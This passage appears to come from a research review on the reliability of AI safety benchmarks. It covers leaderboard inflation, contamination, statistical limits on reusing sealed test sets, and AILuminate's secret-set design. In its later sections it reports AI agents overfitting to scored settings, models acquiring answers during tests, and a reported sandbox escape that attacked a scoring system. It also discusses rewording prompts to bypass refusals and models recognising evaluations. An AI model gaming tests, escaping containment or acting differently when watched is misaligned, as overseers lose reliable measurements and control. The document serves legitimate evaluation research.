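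LMArena disputes how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the best of several variants and published two inconsistent estimates: about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

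The disagreement is partly about what counts as inflation. If one variant is really better, choosing it is good engineering, and only the part of its score due to luck is inflation. The size of that part depends on the number of votes. With margins of error like those for Singh and colleagues' two identical copies, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

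LMArena also replies that the luck fades as new users vote, and that any developer may test as many variants as LMArena's system can handle. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena plans to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. New votes do help. If LMArena pools old and new votes, 3,000 new ones would halve a bias from the first 3,000. But Simon Willison, a blogger, pointed out that LMArena's first response skipped the main complaint, that developers could leave their other scores unpublished. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking, so neither side is neutral.

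A fixed safety test collects no new votes that would gradually correct a lucky score. If a developer tests 27 models on the same 200 prompts and reports only the best score, the inflation from luck stays in that score.

Singh and colleagues also measured how training on material similar to a test affects scores. They trained a model on different mixes of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts that resembles Chatbot Arena. As the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against another model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a fixed set judged by a language model does not represent its ranking. This is a fair objection to the claim about Chatbot Arena, but fixed sets with automated judges are common in safety testing.

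### Public safety prompts

There is little direct evidence about safety tests. The ideal study would take models that refuse well-known harmful prompts and give them new ones with the same content and difficulty. The studies from 2025 and 2026 come close in different ways, but none matches its new prompts to the old ones as carefully as GSM1k did.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guard models, which screen requests before a chatbot answers them, on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 new ones. All nine guards with published scores for both groups did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, dropped the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

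These gaps reflect several effects. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through will score higher on the public prompts. Young's totals allow a rough comparison on harmful prompts alone. LlamaGuard-3-8B, with a reported drop of 26.2 points, caught about 21% of the public harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so it may have no gap on harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the harmless prompts do not explain its drop.

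Difficulty might explain the gap between scores on the public and new prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to hide harmful aims behind professional language, whereas many of the public ones were blunt. One new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that lets it through has arguably made no mistake. Young accepts that the results cannot prove contamination.

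Other researchers reworded requests without changing their substance. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a median refusal rate of 94% for harmful prompts like those in public benchmarks, and 65% after surface rewording. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, reworded AdvBench, a well-known list of 520 harmful requests, and found that the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%.

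Rewording a prompt can change its difficulty even if the subject stays the same. A model might fail on the reworded version because it had memorized the original prompts, because it had learned to react to alarming words in general, or because the new version was harder to recognize. Only the first is contamination, although the second is also a form of overfitting if developers trained on prompts full of such words. Running the same comparison on models that predate the benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic, would help to separate these explanations.

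AdvBench's many near-copies also make overfitting likely. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of its requests are nearly identical to another request in the list. If a developer trains on a random half of AdvBench and tests on the rest, many test items will have a near-copy in the training half. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* included 250 AdvBench prompts in its training data but avoided this problem by keeping each group of near-copies entirely in either the training data or the test data.

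Developers can also search their training data for test items. *InvThink* (2025), which introduces a method for making models safer, reports finding no 13-word sequence from its training data in the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public refusal test. This rules out long verbatim copies in the data the study added. The search did not cover the underlying model's earlier training, and it would miss paraphrases and prompts shorter than 13 words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination, and that tests which look only at a model's answers must separate exposure from ordinary difficulty.

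The ability tests give some idea of what a properly matched safety test might find. The gaps on the arithmetic twin ranged from zero to about 8 points, and leakage was probably not their only cause. The strongest models had little or no gap, perhaps because they could solve the problems without having seen them. Strong models may still show a gap on a safety test, because a model can refuse a famous prompt by recognizing it, which is easier to learn than recognizing harm in general.

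Small inflations also matter more when the measured rate is close to zero. Overfitting that raises an arithmetic score from 72% to 80% makes the model look moderately better than it is, but overfitting that lowers an attack success rate by the same 8 points, from 10% to 2%, hides four out of every five successful attacks.

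## How many times can a held-out test be used?

A team can test hundreds of systems on one holdout if it chose all of them before seeing any scores, but a few dozen tests can be too many if each score influences the choice of the next system. Statisticians have worked out limits on the error in both cases, which can help evaluators decide how many times to use a sealed test set.

### Systems chosen in advance

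Suppose a sealed set holds n prompts, drawn at random from a much larger population of similar prompts, and an evaluator runs one defense on it once. The defense's true attack success rate is its rate across the whole population. The measured rate will miss the true one by some amount, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large miss:

chance of an error greater than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2ε²n)

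If the evaluator tests k defenses, the chance that at least one measurement misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate chances. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small acceptable risk, δ, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one defense, and at most 6.4 points for every one of a hundred defenses. Even ten thousand defenses raise the limit only to 8.0 points, because k sits inside a logarithm.

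The formula is conservative because it allows for a true rate of 50%, where measured rates vary most by chance. If every defense has a true rate near 10%, the usual approximation gives a margin of error of about 1.9 points for one defense and 3.3 points for a hundred.

These errors still favor whichever system ranks first, even if nobody has seen the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly sampling each benchmark's tasks at random, ranking the models again and recording how much of each new winner's score was luck. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points.

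### What feedback changes

The formula works only if someone could have listed all k systems before the first test. A developer who reads a score, changes the defense and tests again breaks this condition, because the new defense depends on the test prompts through the score. One version of this is adjusting a model's training settings to suit the test set, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes as common practice. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the same kind of dependence is one of the main reasons research findings are often false.

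Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used random guesses to show how badly feedback can distort a score. Their example adapts easily to a guard model that must label 1,000 sealed prompts as harmful or harmless:

1. The developer submits 100 programs that label prompts by coin flip, each with its own set of flips. Every program has a true accuracy of 50%, but chance typically moves its measured score about 1.6 points up or down.
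2. The developer keeps the programs that scored above 50%, roughly half of them. Their scores average about 51.3%.
3. The developer submits a final program that labels each prompt by a majority vote of the programs kept.

Each program in the vote is right slightly more often than wrong on the test prompts, and voting adds up these small advantages. The final program will score about 57%, or about 71% if the developer starts with 1,000 programs instead of 100. On new prompts it is still right only half the time, because the test scores gave no information about them. The developer has raised the test score by up to 21 points without seeing any of the test prompts.

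The gain from k tests on n examples grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many tests double it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives this as the worst case for any test with two possible answers per question. For systems chosen in advance, the error grows only with √(ln k / n).

Developers can do something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who follows the ordinary procedure of finding the features that correlate with the right answer in both the practice data and the holdout, then combining them into one classifier. The answers were random, so there was nothing to learn, but with 500 features the classifier still scored over 63% on a holdout of 10,000 items.

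An exact score on n prompts can take n + 1 values, and each could lead the developer to test a different system next. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that up to (n + 1)^(k−1) systems are therefore possible by test k, and the union bound has to cover them all. After 50 tests on 1,000 prompts, the limit on the error is 41 percentage points, which is useless. To lower it, the evaluator has to report less informative results.

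### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 2 points, and then treats each submission as follows:

1. Measure its score on the sealed set, in private.
2. Compare that score with the best one published so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
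4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a 2-point margin, the best score can improve at most about 50 times, however many systems people submit, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. The coin-flip trick soon stops working because few random programs beat the best earlier score by 2 points.

Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true best, no matter how the developer uses the answers. With a well-chosen margin, the error is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n prompts. The number of submissions again appears only inside a logarithm, but because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many prompts, compared with four times as many for an ordinary test. The bound is also too loose to be useful for small tests. With 100 submissions and 1,000 prompts, even the best margin guarantees only that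 the error is at most about 33 points.

The Ladder did much better in trials than this guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tried the coin-flip trick on a test with 4,000 items, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the data. The bias was no larger than they would expect by chance among the random guesses. They also re-scored 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. The main drawback is that developers get no score for a small improvement and cannot tell whether a submission fell just short or did far worse.

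Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and told developers only whether a submission had beaten the best so far. They allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. The error bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 16. With 5,000 test items, the error is at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh.

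The same arithmetic shows what an evaluator can guarantee after 50 tests under different rules. The figures are the largest possible errors in percentage points, at 95% confidence:

| What the developer learns | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 tests are over | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Whether each system beat the best, up to 7 improvements | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Whether each system beat the best, with no cap | 13.7 | 4.3 |
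| Every exact score | 41 | 15 |

The cap on improvements matters more as the number of submissions grows. After 1,000 submissions on 5,000 items, the limit is 6.4 points with a cap of seven improvements and 26 points without one.

In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, such sparse feedback did not make development much harder. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. On separate data, the agents that got one-bit answers did as well as those that got full scores, or slightly better.

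The Ladder's guarantee assumes a single ranking. Safety reports often give separate results for each type of harm or attack, and for how often the system refuses harmless requests. A system can then be the best on any of these measures, and each new best reveals information about the held-out test. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a modest number of separate criteria is enough to bring back the worst case, in which the number of items needed grows with √k instead of ln k.

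Allouah and Duchi also ran a version of the coin-flip trick on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission randomly sent every question to one of two real models, and a final submission combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one setup, the evaluator published a submission's task-by-task scores unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task. The final system then falsely took first place in 95% of trials, meaning that it led on the reused items but not on held-out ones. Publishing only new records in the overall score cut this to 49%. That is still high, but most of these trials involved more than 32,000 submissions, and a new record could beat the last by any amount. On one benchmark, requiring each new overall record to beat the last by at least half a point cut the rate from 56% to 8%. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

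### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, answers questions from the practice set whenever it can. The evaluator holds both the practice set and the sealed set, and sets a threshold and a budget. For each system, the evaluator:

1. measures the attack success rate on both sets;
2. adds a little random noise to the threshold, so that the developer cannot work out exactly where it lies;
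3. reports the practice rate if the two rates differ by less than the noisy threshold;
4. otherwise reports the sealed rate, with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget;
5. stops answering when the budget runs out.

A developer whose systems do equally well on both sets learns almost nothing about the sealed set and can keep testing for a long time, because only overfit systems use up the budget. While some budget remains, every answer is close to the truth with high probability. The number of sealed prompts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget.

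The constants make this guarantee impractical for safety testing. To keep 100 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the proof as written requires about 55 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and they chose looser ones in their simulation. With the looser settings, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting that had produced the false 63%.

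The threshold is also a problem when rates are close to zero. Dwork and colleagues set theirs at 4 percentage points. At that setting, a defense that lets through 2% of the practice attacks and 5% of the sealed ones would usually get a reported rate of 2%, which leaves out more than half of the successful sealed attacks. A smaller threshold would detect the difference, but it would need more prompts and use up the budget faster.

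### Why practice is often kinder

Years of reuse did little damage to ImageNet or to most of the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied. One reason is that competing models tend to get the same items wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that both were right or both were wrong about a picture 85% of the time. With the same accuracies but independent errors, the figure would have been 62%.

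Similar models' scores also tend to be off in the same direction, so testing a second one adds little to the chance of a misleading score. Under the ordinary union bound, an evaluator could test about 257,000 classifiers chosen in advance on 50,000 pictures and be 95% confident that every score was within 1 percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. In an automated search for better image classifiers, where earlier results guided later choices, the models agreed even more often, about 97.5% of the time.

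Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and safety defenses may be less alike than those classifiers are. Twenty versions of one filter probably fail on many of the same attacks, but a filter and a retrained model may fail on quite different ones.

ImageNet also has 1,000 possible answers per picture. Feldman and colleagues proved that it is harder to overfit to a test using only its scores when there are many possible answers. Most safety graders choose between two, such as refused and complied, so safety tests get little of this protection.

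Successful methods are also usually simple to describe. Bertran and colleagues had one AI agent develop a model using scores from a test set, then summarized its approach in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A fresh agent with the summary and the training data, but no access to the test, matched the original at 38 of 41 stages of development. A summary that short cannot hold much information about individual test items. But when the researchers gave agents the test items and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data at 38 of 102 stages, and fresh agents could not reproduce the advantage.

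AI agents can overfit without such instructions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write programs for graphics chips and keep revising them to run faster. Of 53 programs that got faster on the scored settings, 16 failed to improve on a held-out setting. One by Claude Opus 4.7 ran about eight times as fast as the original on the scored settings but 10% slower on the held-out one. The model had written a fast path for a value that all the scored settings shared. In two of the 16 cases the hardware left no room for improvement, but most of the others were tuned to the scored settings, and two gave wrong results on the held-out one.

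Bertran and colleagues' agents probably overfit less because they worked with thousands of hidden items, while Gallego's models saw detailed results for a few settings that a program could recognize. Gallego also deliberately made the held-out settings different from the scored ones, so some of the failures came from the change in conditions and would not have appeared on new items similar to the scored ones.

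### Rules for a sealed safety set

Before the first submission, evaluators should set a query budget, the number of times anyone may test on the sealed set. The budget should count every run, including those a developer abandons, and apply to each company rather than each account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

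The evaluator's answers should give no more detail than the decision requires. For a release decision, the evaluator could report only pass or fail and end the process at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the tenth attempt is whatever the developer would have submitted after nine failures, and the evaluator can treat ten attempts as ten systems chosen in advance. With 1,000 prompts, the limit on the error rises only from 4.3 points for one attempt to 5.5 points for ten. Dwork and colleagues count possible answers in a similar way in SparseValidate, a second algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of yeses.

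Suppose passing requires an attack success rate of at most 5% on 1,000 prompts, and a defense has a true rate of 7%. It has about a 0.6% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten different defenses that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is at most about 6%. An evaluator who finds that too high can lower the 5% limit or allow fewer attempts. A developer whose defense fails learns nothing about what to fix, so the evaluator should also provide a practice set drawn from the same population.

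Rotation means replacing the sealed prompts with fresh ones from time to time. It limits the damage from a leak but leaves fewer prompts for each test. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 prompts and expects five tests. Using 1,000 fresh prompts for each test keeps all five errors below 5.1 points. Using all 5,000 every time and reporting only yes or no keeps them below 2.7 points. If the evaluator reports exact scores, the limit for the reused set rises to 6.1 points, so fresh prompts are better.

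Outsiders may suspect that an evaluator picked easy prompts for a favored company. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prove that a sample was drawn at random from a fixed private collection. The method is intended for audits, in which the owner reveals the sampled items, but an evaluator could use the same kind of draw to choose the prompts for each rotation.

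Evaluators should retire a held-out set when its allotted uses run out or when anyone outside the evaluation team learns what is in it. In Gallego's study, the instructions for three tasks revealed the held-out setting by mistake, and in four cases a model wrote special code for that setting and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, that code no longer appeared. A retired set can still serve as a practice set, and publishing it lets outsiders check the quality of the prompts.

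### New items must come from the same population

Every limit here assumes that the test prompts are independent random draws from one population, and that the true rate is the rate in that population. A new kind of attack is outside that population, and drawing more prompts from the same population cannot correct for that.

Near-copies break the assumption that prompts are independent. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, and a defense blocks either all or none of each group, the test provides only as much information as 100 independent prompts. The limit for a single test then rises from 4.3 points to 13.6. Evaluators should therefore count groups rather than prompts. Golchin and Wetter's findings on AdvBench suggest that the two counts can differ greatly.

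Rotation can break the assumption too. If an evaluator writes a new set each year, the sets may differ in difficulty, as the replacement test sets for ImageNet did, and a change in a company's score could reflect the prompts rather than the defense. It is safer to write all the prompts at the start, shuffle them and divide them into sets, but the later sets will then contain no attacks invented after the prompts were written.

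## Do secret safety tests hold up better than public ones?

Secrecy makes it much harder for developers to train on a test, but there is little direct evidence that secret safety tests stay accurate longer than public ones. AILuminate, a safety test with matching practice and secret sets, could provide that evidence, but its documentation doesn't include a comparison of the two.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and described the model as having trained only on the separate training questions. Anthropic then corrected the card because the model had also trained on the public test questions. It replaced the scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. If every puzzle had been public, Anthropic might have had no clean score to report.

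### How AILuminate works

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot responds safely to requests for harmful material. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm and unqualified medical advice.

Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Each prompt is a single message from a user who asks for something harmful, either directly or with a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None of these users is an expert attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that experts would get substantially more unsafe responses.

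MLCommons randomly drew a practice set and an official set from the same pool, each with 12,000 English prompts and 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can request the practice set and use it during development. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and bases its published grades on it. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting.

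The grader is secret too. It combines the verdicts of several language models, some of which MLCommons trained for the task, and people check a small share of its decisions. A developer with a copy could use it to block every response that it would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, but some harmful responses would still reach users because the grader makes mistakes.

Developers can take the practice test in two ways, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the benchmark. They can run the prompts themselves offline with an open-source grader, or use MLCommons' online service, which runs the test with the secret grader. The only results they may publish under the MLCommons name are official ones.

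A system's score is the share of its responses that the grader marks as unsafe. MLCommons divides this by a reference score, which is the worse score of the two small open models that do best on the test. A system with no more than half the reference score gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference score gets "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score of at most 0.1%, or 12 unsafe responses in 12,000.

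Anyone can download 1,200 of the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe these as a tenth of the practice set, but MLCommons describes them in its guide as a tenth of the official test. If the guide is right, developers can train on part of the official test. The damage would be limited, because a system that responds unsafely to 5% of prompts could lower its measured rate only to about 4.5% by learning to answer all the public ones safely.

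Researchers already train on the public prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a project that put 533 of them into a training set and another 100 into a test set, alongside prompts from a second public benchmark. The researchers kept the two sets separate, but they acknowledge that the test was no longer new to them by the end, because they had scored earlier versions of their models on the same test prompts.

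### What a gap between the two sets would show

MLCommons split the prompts at random, as Kaggle usually does, so it can measure overfitting directly by comparing a system's results on the practice and official sets.

Chance would have little effect on the comparison. If a system's true unsafe rate is 5% on both sets, the difference between its two measured rates has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 12,000) ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.3 percentage points.

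A gap of 1 point would therefore be hard to explain by chance. Within a single hazard, where each set has 1,000 prompts, chance could produce a gap of nearly 2 points.

MLCommons could calculate the gap between practice and official scores for any system that has taken both the online practice test and the official test, since the same grader marks both. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor the guide gives a figure. MLCommons calls the online practice test a "very close approximation" to the official one, and expects the offline version to perform "broadly" the same under most circumstances. That may well be true of a system that nobody has tuned on the practice prompts. But MLCommons also invites developers to keep testing on those prompts until their model is ready, and a gap would be most likely to appear under those conditions.

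The grader could also create a gap by itself. MLCommons trained parts of it on responses to practice prompts, so it may make fewer mistakes on the practice set than on the official one. Most of its mistakes are false alarms, because MLCommons designed it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible. Fewer false alarms would lower a system's practice rate even if its developer had never seen the prompts.

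A control model would help separate the two causes. MLCommons already tests OLMo, an older model with public training data, to show how difficult the benchmark is. If OLMo also did half a point better on the practice set, the grader would be the likely cause, and MLCommons could subtract that half point from other systems' gaps.

On the other hand, the gap could miss some overfitting. MLCommons let suppliers write several variants of one prompt, as long as they were not essentially the same. A random split will often put some variants in each set, as with AdvBench's near-copies, so training on the practice prompts will also raise the official score and narrow the gap.

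The two sets also share a style, because their prompts come from the same suppliers, who followed the same instructions and wrote for the same two kinds of user. A model that learns to recognize this style will do well on both sets but may fail when real users word their requests differently. MLCommons could test for this by rewording some official prompts, as Golchin and Wetter did with AdvBench.

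MLCommons (2026) expects AILuminate to become less accurate as it ages and is building a system to decide when to retire a prompt. One reason to retire a prompt is that it no longer separates safer systems from less safe ones, which might happen because models have memorized it or have become safer. Since new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, MLCommons plans to recheck the mix of hazards and difficulty after each change.

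MLCommons also points to AILuminate's longevity score of 75 out of 100 from BenchRisk, a framework that covers 57 ways benchmarks can fail. The median among 26 benchmarks was 5. The score is a good sign for AILuminate's design, but it rates the benchmark and doesn't measure how much systems' scores have inflated.

### A comparison of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks, most of which test abilities rather than safety. They measured saturation, which is when a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart, and rated it high or very high for 29 of the 60. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

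The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence against secrecy because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, about the same share as in the whole group, the true share among private benchmarks could still be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Saturation is also different from inflation. Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical uncertainty in those scores. If leaked answers raised all five scores by 10 points, the gap would stay the same. If only the leading developer trained on the answers, the gap would widen and the benchmark would look less saturated. A secret test can also become saturated because models have mastered the skill it measures.

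The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the index handles uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With the square root of 500, about 22, the formula gives a saturation of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full 500, it gives about 0.14, which counts as low.

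When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks remained similar. The public-private comparison therefore probably depends less on this choice than the headline figure of 29 does.

Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the index, since scores on a smaller test are more uncertain. When the researchers looked at age alone, the trend was modest and could be due to chance, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when they analyzed all the properties together.

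Regular updates did not guarantee that a benchmark stayed useful for ranking models. LiveBench, which adds new questions to limit contamination, had a saturation of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Those models may have been similarly skilled, or the test may have been too small to separate them.

### Prompts that pass through a company's servers

Evaluators usually test a commercial model through its API, the connection that lets other programs use it, so they have to send the company every prompt. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the company can log these prompts and that they may end up in later training data. A single official AILuminate test through an API sends all 12,000 secret prompts to the company's servers.

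Scale AI, which ranks models on secret tests called SEAL, blocks models that may have seen the prompts. This protects the rankings but makes a company's progress harder to track, because its next model may need a new set of prompts.

Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger a company's abuse filters, so MLCommons makes agreements with companies to let its test through. But these agreements may also help a company identify the test traffic. A dishonest company could save the prompts or answer them with a safer version of its system than the public gets.

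MLCommons forbids companies from advertising a result for a system that differs from the one it tested. It checks compliance through technical measures and developers' declarations, and can permanently ban a system for violations. It also refuses to run official tests on demand, which limits how much a developer can learn by repeating them.

Ghosh and colleagues report that for version 1.0, MLCommons also did not search the internet for leaked prompts or add canaries, which are distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model trained on a file. The organization did adopt a policy of adding new prompts from time to time and comparing results on old and new ones.

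Reserve prompts could make that comparison more informative. MLCommons could test a company's next model on official prompts that the company's servers have already handled and on reserve prompts that they haven't. If MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, a clear difference in results would suggest that the company had kept and used the old prompts. The test would not detect a company that had logged the prompts without using them.

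In its face recognition tests, NIST has companies submit their algorithms and runs them all on the same data, which it doesn't share with the companies. Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps the data secret even after the evaluation ends. NIST publishes its methods, detailed results and analyses of errors, including differences between demographic groups.

Developers of leading language models are often unwilling to hand over the weights because they are valuable. Secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware whose operator cannot read the data inside, could in principle let developers run a secret test without seeing it.

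### Contamination without a leaked test

A model can have an unfair advantage on a test even if nobody leaks it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination:

- **Direct:** the test items themselves are in the training data.
- **Derivative:** the training data contains the sources from which someone wrote the items.
- **Temporal:** the model trained on data from after the event it has to predict, so it can recall the outcome.
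- **Distributional:** the training data contains so many similar items that the model learns their pattern instead of the intended skill.
- **Acquired:** the model obtains the answers during the test.

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. For example, a company might base secret genetics questions on published case reports. A model trained on those reports could answer from memory without having seen the questions.

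How much this matters depends on what the test is for. If the company wants to know whether a model can reason about new cases, recall inflates the score. If it wants to know whether the model could give an attacker dangerous information, the score is accurate, because information the model recalls is just as dangerous as information it works out.

In refusal tests, the right response is usually to refuse, so the model seldom has a hidden fact to recall. These tests have a different weakness, which is that a model can learn the typical form of a harmful test prompt. This is called distributional contamination. MLCommons forbids the most direct version of it, in which developers study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse those topics. Keeping the test prompts private does not enforce that rule, because the categories are public and the practice prompts resemble the official ones.

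Angulo and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could apply their categories. Two people who had not helped design the scheme read the same company reports, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. They coded how fully each covered the five kinds of contamination and three other features, such as how the test population was divided.

The two coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, their agreement on the eight features ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one coder repeated some of the work, agreement between the two attempts was 0.84.

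The lowest figures are partly a result of the statistic. Very few documents discussed derivative or distributional contamination, so the coders agreed 79% of the time, nearly always that it was absent. Agreement of that kind adds almost nothing to the statistic. The problem with acquired contamination was more serious, because the coders agreed on only 55% of documents and many of their disagreements were about whether the category applied at all.

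This makes the scheme unreliable for comparing how openly companies report acquired contamination, but it doesn't weaken the argument that a private test set leaves other routes to contamination open, because the coders judged what the documents disclosed, not whether any model was contaminated. None of the documents covered all five kinds of contamination.

### Answers found during a test

Acquired contamination has become easier to observe as models have gained access to the web and other tools. NIST reviewed records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a solution online, one in which OpenAI's o3 had, and none for the other models it examined.

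Anthropic found more cases on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. In 2026 it corrected two models' scores after an improved check flagged answers they had reached in unintended ways. The check flagged 11 answers from a system of several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the system still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

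Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended more on the leaks. In a similar setup, it solved only five of its 11 flagged problems on the second attempt, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Both corrections were small, and the second attempts show that a model may be able to solve a problem honestly even if it first found a shortcut. But the corrections cover only the cases Anthropic detected. Its original check missed some of them, so the improved one may have missed others.

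Secrecy helps because a model cannot find a test's answers on the web if nobody has put them there. However, it may find them in files the evaluator left in the test environment, and a capable model might break out of that environment.

Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. Some transcripts had been altered, so evaluators could not rely on them alone to establish what happened. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and the frequency of such escapes cannot be estimated from one incident, but it shows that keeping a file off the internet may not be enough to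 keep it from a model.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Evaluation awareness can also undermine a secret test, because a prompt's wording or situation may look artificial even to a model that has never seen it. Angulo and colleagues accept that evaluation awareness threatens the measurement, but they leave it out of their five categories because it gives the model no information about the answers.

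Models might be able to tell that AILuminate is a test because its prompts come from contractors rather than real conversations. Ghosh and colleagues considered recorded conversations almost impossible to use because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. Fifteen volunteers each checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, across four languages, and generally found them satisfactory, but models may notice different clues than people do.

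If a model recognized these prompts as tests and behaved more cautiously, it would probably do so on the practice, official and reserve sets alike. Fresh secret prompts in the same style would not expose the problem. A comparison with similar requests from real users would be more useful, but evaluators would have to protect users' privacy and match the two sets of requests for difficulty.

### Who checks a secret test?

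Outsiders cannot look for faults in prompts they cannot read. OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine each task and its tests. Truong and colleagues point out that private benchmarks prevent independent researchers from repeating results or studying particular errors.

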